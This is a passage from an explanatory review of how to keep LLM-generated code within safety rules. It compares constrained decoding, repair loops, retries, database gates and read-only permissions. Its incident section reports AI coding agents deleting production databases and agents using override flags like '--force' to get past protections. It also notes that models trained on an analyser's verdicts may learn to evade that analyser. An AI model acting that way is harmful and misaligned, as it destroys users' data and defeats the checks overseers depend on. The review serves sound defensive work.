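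*GrammarRL* (2026) uses a reward that depends more on content. A fixed copy of the model estimates how likely the output is given the request, and how likely the request is given the output. An empty or generic answer scores poorly on the second estimate because nobody could reconstruct the request from it. This training raised scores under constraints by an average of 9.8 points on three structured-output tasks, without slowing generation. None of the tasks involved writing programs, so it is unclear how well the method would work for code.

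### Complete and incomplete grammars

TypeScript is too complicated for a complete type constrainer, so Biagiola and colleagues also ran an experiment with TOML, a simple configuration file format whose syntax can be fully described by a short grammar. They gave three models 100 tasks each, ten times over, and compared unconstrained generation with generation under the full grammar and under four versions that each forbid something harmless but can still express every setting. The first forbids comments, and the second forbids dotted keys, a shorthand for nested settings. The third forbids all optional spaces, while the fourth forbids them only before an equals sign, so the model has to write `port= 80` instead of `port = 80`.

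The table gives the percentage of files that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |

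The complete grammar raised Gemma's score by 54% and Qwen-2.5-32B's by 2.5% over unconstrained generation. Without constraints, Qwen-2.5-32B wrote 102 invalid files out of 1,000, and 66 of those contained conflicting keys, which the grammar cannot detect. The newest model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, gained nothing because it already made almost no syntax errors.

The same model's greatest loss, 97%, came when the grammar forbade a single space. Nearly all of those attempts ran out of time or tokens, so the figure depends partly on the limits of 60 seconds and 512 tokens. Still, a tiny restriction can ruin a strong model's output, while forbidding comments, a whole feature of the language, caused no loss. The loss depends more on how strongly the model tends to write the forbidden text, and on whether it can continue sensibly without that text, than on how many programs the constraint rules out.

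### Why masking distorts even with a perfect constrainer

Suppose a constrainer is both sound and complete for the rule against updates. Someone asks for the overdue invoices, and the model begins its query with WITH 90% of the time and with SELECT 10% of the time. After WITH, it usually writes an UPDATE, so only 1% of its continuations follow the rule, compared with 90% after SELECT. The numbers are invented to make the effect easy to see.

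If the software generated whole queries and discarded those that broke the rule, the remaining queries would follow the model's own probabilities, given that the rule holds. Out of 1,000 queries, 900 would begin with WITH, and 9 of those would obey the rule. The other 100 would begin with SELECT, and 90 of those would obey it. Of the 99 remaining queries, 9 would begin with WITH, or about 9%.

Token masking gives a different result. At the first step, the mask permits both openings because each has at least one continuation that follows the rule, so the model still chooses WITH 90% of the time. The mask blocks UPDATE only later, which forces the model into one of its rare read-only continuations.

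| Opening | Model's probability | Continuations that keep the rule | Share after discarding violations | Share after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WITH | 90% | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| SELECT | 10% | 90% | 91% | 10% |

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the same effect with strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The rule allows 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1, so each of the 17 should have a probability of 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is still 0 half of the time, and only zeros may follow it, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

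To correct the distortion, the software has to weigh each token by the chance that the model will go on to keep the rule. Let *c* be this chance for a given prefix. The corrected probability of the next token is

$$P^*(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}) = \frac{P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})\, c(y_1, \ldots, y_n)}{\sum_t P(t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})\, c(y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}, t)}.$$

The formula for masking is the same, except that it replaces *c* with 1 whenever *c* is above zero, so a continuation that the model would choose once in a million attempts counts as much as one it would always choose. For the opening WITH, the corrected formula gives 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9), which is the 9% found above.

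Despite this distortion, masking with a complete constrainer never makes a permitted program less likely, because at each step the software divides the probability of each permitted token by their total, which is at most one. In the example, read-only queries that begin with SELECT rise from 9% to 10% of the output, and those that begin with WITH rise from 0.9% to 90%. A complete type constrainer should therefore not reduce the share of working programs, as long as generation finishes in time. The losses in the re-test must come from the constrainer's gaps, its crashes and the limits on time and tokens.

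The distortion wastes much of the possible gain. Suppose that 80% of the read-only SELECT queries return the right customers, but only 20% of the read-only WITH queries do, because the model was likely to write something else. Without enforcement, about 7% of all queries would be both right and read-only. Masking would raise this to 26%. Discarding violations and trying again would raise it to 75%, but would take about ten attempts per answer.

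### Grammar-aligned decoding and its cost

Nobody knows *c* in advance, and calculating it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) presents an algorithm, ASAp, that approaches the corrected probabilities while still returning only grammatical output.

ASAp therefore learns from its own samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that it starts with estimates of *c* that are too high and lowers them whenever a sample reveals invalid continuations. In the example, it would begin by treating WITH and SELECT as equally safe, as masking does. Suppose the first sample begins `WITH late AS (`, and the model then gives UPDATE a probability of 99%. ASAp subtracts that from its estimate for the prefix. If every query that began with WITH used the same words, the probability of choosing WITH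 would drop to about 8% on the next attempt, close to the correct 9%. But the model might call the subquery `late` once and `overdue` the next time, and ASAp would discover the problem separately for each name.

Enforcement therefore requires extra generation, especially when violations can take many forms. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) compare the methods by how far they go back after an error. Masking goes back one token, which is fast but keeps the earlier text that led to the error. ASAp returns to the beginning. Their own method goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where the model was unsure what to write, which trades some accuracy for speed.

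Princis and colleagues describe two other corrections that approach the right probabilities. Sequential Monte Carlo builds many partial programs at once and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. It uses more memory but runs well on graphics processors. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a complete program and repeatedly rewrites everything after some point. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), most tools still use plain masking because it is simple.

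The extra time may be small for the invoice assistant, because its queries are short and ten attempts might take only a few seconds. A tenfold increase would be hard to accept for a coding agent that writes hundreds of lines at a time.

### From type errors to safety rules

Even perfect enforcement of a safety rule can lower functional correctness, because it can block code that works. For example, a query that breaks the rule against updates may still return the right customers. Blocking a program with a type error removes no working code, because the program would not have compiled.

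Of the ten programs used earlier to explain secure-pass@*k*, seven returned the right customers, but three of those also changed the database. If the software discards these three and replaces them with programs in the same proportions as the remaining seven, 4/7 of its answers will be both correct and safe. Functional correctness falls from 70% to 57%, while secure-pass@1 rises from 40% to 57%. Enforcement would therefore look harmful to anyone who measured only functional correctness.

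Some prohibitions exclude no useful code. *PackMonitor* (2026) prevents a model from naming nonexistent software packages during decoding. A program that depends on such a package would normally fail, so this rule resembles the type rules.

Enforcing the rule against updates should also lose little working code when a read-only query can answer the request. In the running example, the model begins with SELECT 97% of the time anyway. The TOML results for comments, and the earlier result that banning comments in Python did not reduce accuracy, suggest that a constrainer does little damage when it forbids something the code does not need.

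The greater danger is a constrainer that forbids more than the rule does. If the model often starts its read-only queries with WITH, the tiny SELECT grammar could have the same effect as the ban on calling functions before defining them. A company can estimate the damage in advance by collecting queries that followed the rule and returned the right answer, then counting how many the constrainer rejects. A similar count would have shown the risk with the TypeScript constrainer, which rejected 23% of one model's valid programs.

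The results on types and syntax offer little guidance on requests that have no read-only answer, because every task in those experiments had a valid solution. If a user asks the assistant to mark an invoice as paid, for example, it should decline, but a standard functional test would count the refusal as a failure.

Masking can make declining unlikely even if the grammar permits it. Suppose the model gives UPDATE a probability of 0.97 for this request, SELECT 0.02 and the start of `CANNOT ANSWER` 0.001, and the constrainer allows only the last two. After rescaling, the model writes a SELECT query about 95% of the time. As with `isNaN`, the output is valid but does not do what the user asked. Also stating the rule in the prompt might make the model more likely to decline, and would take much less effort than training the model to fit the constrainer better. None of these experiments tested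 that combination for a safety rule.

### The missing experiment

No study discussed here has enforced a safety prohibition on current models and measured working code and violations together. Maghera and colleagues used a model from 2023 and did not report how many programs worked, though they warn that masking likely tokens may reduce output quality. Fu and colleagues measured security and function together, but only with models from 2024 or earlier. Biagiola and colleagues included one recent model, but only for TOML syntax.

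The missing experiment could use the rule against updates and several current open-weight models. Only half of the requests would have a read-only answer. Each model would answer every request in four ways: with the rule only in the prompt, with token masking, with repeated attempts until a checker accepts the query, and with masking only after a first attempt has failed. All four methods would need the same limit on computing time, or the one that makes the most attempts would have an advantage.

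The researchers would run every query on a copy of the database and report five outcomes separately: a right answer without a violation, a wrong answer without a violation, a justified refusal, an unjustified refusal, and a violation. They would count queries that ran out of time as failures but list them separately, because a faster constrainer might finish them in time. They would also run the constrainer on the good queries that each model wrote without constraints and count how many it rejected. If masking produced fewer right answers than repeated attempts did, that count would help show whether gaps in the constrainer or the distortion from masking had caused the loss.

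## Is preventing a violation better than catching it?

Xu prefers to enforce a rule while the model generates code, so that the bad program never exists. He argues that static and runtime checks can detect an error but "cannot correct it". If a filter rejects the invoice assistant's UPDATE, the records are safe, but the person in accounts still has no list of overdue customers.

However, software can send a rejected program back to the model with an error message, or request a new one. Xu's own prototype sent back error messages in the music player test. OpenAI's o3-mini failed on its first attempt to raise the volume, produced a different error on its second, and succeeded on its third.

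Such a loop starts only when there is an error to report. In most of Xu's failed cases there was none, because the code ran normally but didn't do what the user had asked. A query that updates the invoices and then lists the right customers also runs without an error, so it starts the loop only if a check for updates flags it.

The timing of the check also matters. A filter that rejects a query before it runs takes some time but leaves the records unchanged, so for the company it prevents the violation just as a constrainer does. If a check finds the update only after it has run, the company has to undo it.

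### How well repair loops work

In the simplest loop, the model receives the analyser's raw report. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) describes a variant in which GPT-4o first explains CodeQL's report and suggests a fix, because the raw report often lacks the detail a model needs.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) measured the effect of one round of repair on code written by four Claude models. Each model wrote Python programs for 26 prompts covering nine common weaknesses. A second language model reviewed the code, and the first model rewrote it using the review and some advice on fixing each weakness. The analysers CodeQL and Bandit then found 42% fewer problems. When the model also received the analysers' reports, the reduction was 57%. The table gives the results with those reports, and "clean" means that neither analyser found a problem.

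| Model | Clean first drafts | Clean after one repair | Rewrites with a new kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 69.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.9% | 75.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.8% | 65.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 67.3% | 17.7% |

The last column covers all 260 programs per model, including those that were already clean. A company could probably avoid some of the new problems by sending back only the programs that fail its check. The same analysers produced the reports and measured the outcome, so part of the gain may come from code that passes their checks without being safer. Surikov also did not measure whether the repaired programs still worked.

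A second fresh draft would have cost less than repair. If two drafts by Haiku 4.5 were independent, at least one would be clean 1 − (1 − 0.306)² = 52% of the time, well below repair's 67.3%. Repair also does better for both Sonnet models, but for Opus 4.8 two fresh drafts would reach 79%. These estimates overstate how well fresh drafts would do, because a prompt that causes a problem once is likely to cause it again. Princis and colleagues found that fresh attempts worked better than showing a model its failed program, but they used much smaller models.

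Later rounds of repair bring smaller gains. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied up to five rounds of repair on files that describe cloud systems, written by two models available in December 2024. After each round, the tool Checkov reported which security checks the file failed. The average pass rate rose from 73.2% to 83.1% after three rounds, reached 83.4% after four and fell to 82.6% after five. Files that passed every check dropped out of later rounds, so these averages cover a changing set of files and are only a rough guide to when to stop.

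In 13.8% of the runs, a repair broke a check that the file had passed. Many of these cases were ambiguous because one file can define several storage areas, and a check may pass for one and fail for another. When Agyekum and Santos counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the share fell to 3.3%. Repairs that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others.

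If the check covers the whole rule, a bad repair only adds another round, because the software checks each version before accepting it. Faults the check doesn't cover are more dangerous. Agyekum and Santos cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which using an analyser to screen revisions raised a measure of hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), ten rounds of revision under each of four kinds of prompt produced 387 vulnerabilities. Prompts that asked for better security still led to 38 of them, the fewest of the four kinds.

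Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, judged repairs by running functional tests and attacks on web applications. Repeated rounds of repair produced more code that was both secure and correct than a single round did. The benefit was clearest when the model had to repair one file and was uneven on whole projects. The invoice assistant's short queries are closer to the single files, so a repair loop should suit them better than a coding agent's larger projects.

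### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a fraction *p* of the model's programs follow the rule and each attempt is independent. With a perfect check, the software needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get a compliant program, and the chance that *n* attempts all break the rule is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Real checks miss some violations. If a check misses a share *m* of them but accepts every compliant program, the share of accepted programs that break the rule is

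$$\frac{m(1-p)}{p + m(1-p)}.$$

The table compares three values of *p*. The last three rows assume that the check misses 5% of violations.

| | *p* = 98% | *p* = 60% | *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed with a perfect check | 1.02 | 1.7 | 50 |
| Chance that five attempts all break the rule | almost 0 | 1% | 90% |
| Accepted programs that break the rule | 0.1% | 3% | 71% |
| Requests that end in a violation, one attempt | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
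| Requests that end in a violation, up to five attempts | 0.1% | 3% | 21% |

The first column resembles the request for overdue invoices, where the model begins with UPDATE only 2% of the time. The last column could be a request to mark an invoice as paid, for which the model almost always writes an UPDATE. Out of 1,000 programs written for a request like this, 20 follow the rule and 980 break it. The check accepts all 20 and misses 49 of the 980 violations, so 49 of the 69 programs it accepts break the rule.

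How much a check protects therefore depends on how often the model already complies. When compliance is rare, retrying also increases the harm, because each attempt is another chance for the check to miss a violation. For a request to change data, the company would do better to stop after the first rejection and pass the request to a person.

Surikov's first drafts fall between these extremes. If a clean report counts as compliance and attempts are again assumed to be independent, five fresh drafts would all fail about 2% of the time for Opus 4.8 and 16% for Haiku 4.5.

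The formula treats missed violations as random, but a fixed filter misses the same violations every time. A filter that doesn't check database functions, for example, will always accept `SELECT close_old_invoices()`. An error message that rules out UPDATE may lead the model to try that function next, so the share of missed violations can rise from one attempt to the next.

A sound constrainer keeps the share of violations at zero whatever the value of *p*, which is its clearest advantage over an imperfect check. But a constrainer whose grammar permits any function call has the same gap as the filter, and masking UPDATE then makes the model more likely to call the function that changes the invoices.

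### Which database will the code reach?

Some violations depend on facts that are not in the program:

```
db = connect(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"])
db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices")
```

The first line takes the database's address from a setting outside the code. The program clears a test table if the setting points to a test copy, but deletes the company's real invoices if it points to production. The tokens are the same in both cases, so neither a constrainer nor a filter that only reads the code can tell them apart. Either could ban DELETE entirely, but developers could not then use the model to clear test data.

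The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a mix-up of this kind, dated 28 July 2026. A coding agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database structure of a developer's personal project. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma, and gave it the address of the live database instead of a disposable one. Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer had given the agent access to production and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. This account is based on the developer's own report.

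Prisma uses the disposable database, called a shadow database, to work out what the real one should look like. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on Prisma's blog, that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. A filter for dangerous commands would probably have allowed this one, because "diff" normally means a comparison. A filter with a list of production addresses could have blocked the command if it contained the live address, but would have had to look up the value if the command contained only the name of a setting.

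A gate between the program and the database can identify which database the program is actually connected to. As a related safeguard, Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database recording the version of its structure, and refuses to apply a change planned for a different version. Madden writes that this stops changes sent to the wrong database, but a test copy often has the same structure as production, and then the markers would match. A "production" label, or a password that only works on the test copy, would be a more direct safeguard. Prisma 8 also no longer uses a shadow database, which removes the cause of this accident. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with the production password from opening its own connection.

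A gate can block a forbidden request but can't correct the program that made it. In Dhuri's experiment, the gate blocked every such request, but the agent still had to find a permitted route or report the problem. Because the program is already running when the gate blocks a request, its earlier steps may have taken effect unless a transaction can cancel them.

The wording of the gate's error message can also affect what the model tries next. According to Madden, some database tools responded to a blocked command by naming the option that overrides the protection, such as `--force`, and agents used it. The invoice assistant's gate could instead return "This account can only read data. Write a SELECT query, or tell the user that you cannot make the change."

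### When two layers are better than one

A constrainer and a gate have different information, which is a reason to use both. The chance that a violation gets past two layers, A and B, is

$$P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A has missed}).$$

If prevention and a later check each miss 5% of violations and their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of violations get past both. If a model breaks the rule in 2% of its programs, a violation then gets through in one program in 20,000, compared with one in 1,000 when only one of them is used.

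If both layers use the same faulty rule, the second factor is one. Suppose a developer builds the constrainer's grammar and the filter from one list of forbidden commands, and the list omits functions that change data. Both will then accept the `setval` query that resets the invoice counter. The filter can still catch programming errors in the constrainer, but it cannot make up for the missing entry.

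Two layers can also miss only some of the same violations. If each layer misses 5% of violations, and 4% of violations use a function that neither covers, at least 4% will get past both. Adding the second layer would then lower the company's miss rate by at most one percentage point.

Two written rules for the same model are especially likely to fail together. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that after an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company's founder wrote that Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules had "failed simultaneously". Both were text in the prompt, and neither could block the deletion request. A similar problem can arise if a developer trains a model with an analyser's verdicts and then uses the same analyser as a filter. The training may teach the model to write violations that the analyser misses,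 and the filter will miss them too.

A read-only account is a better addition to a filter because it restricts permissions instead of checking text. It would stop the call to `setval` even if the filter's author didn't know that function existed. Both would still fail if the program found an administrator's password and connected with it, so the company also has to keep such passwords where the program can't get them.

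Prompting and training support a check differently, by raising *p*. In the example above, raising *p* from 60% to 98% cuts the share of accepted programs that break the rule from 3% to 0.1%. The real improvement may be smaller if the remaining violations are subtle ones that the check tends to miss.

### Testing all the methods on one rule

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested 66 published techniques for improving generated code, including prompting, training, changes to decoding and repair loops. Kadam ran them on one model, Gemma 4 31B, with a shared set of benchmarks, and compared them with a simple baseline in which the model writes about four programs for each task and software keeps the one ranked best, mainly by analysers.

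Only one technique beat this baseline on its main goal by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse. With 66 comparisons, chance would produce about two such wins. These results favour generating several programs and checking them over more elaborate methods, at least for general code quality.

The security results also depend on the measure used. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 produced code that triggered fewer detector warnings than the baseline, but only six scored higher than the baseline on code that was both secure and working. In a separate test on four models, a loop that sent analyser reports back to the model removed more than 60% of the security problems the analysers found in single drafts, but did no better than the baseline on security tests that ran the code.

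On two of the models, the share of the baseline's chosen programs that passed a set of hidden tests fell as the software drew more candidates. An imperfect ranking can cause this, because a larger pool contains more bad programs that happen to rank well.

Kadam's comparison covers readability, speed and security in general. It does not measure how often code produced with each technique breaks one explicit prohibition, and it leaves out gates and database permissions. To settle whether prevention is better, researchers could extend the experiment proposed in the previous section to test every method, including training and gates, on the same rule, requests and models.

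The researchers would first measure *p* for each request with no enforcement, to compare the methods where compliance is common and where it is rare. In some runs, the connection would point to a production copy when the request was meant for the test database. For each violation, they would record which methods would have stopped it, including those not active in that run. If the filter and the constrainer missed the same programs, the company would gain little by using both.
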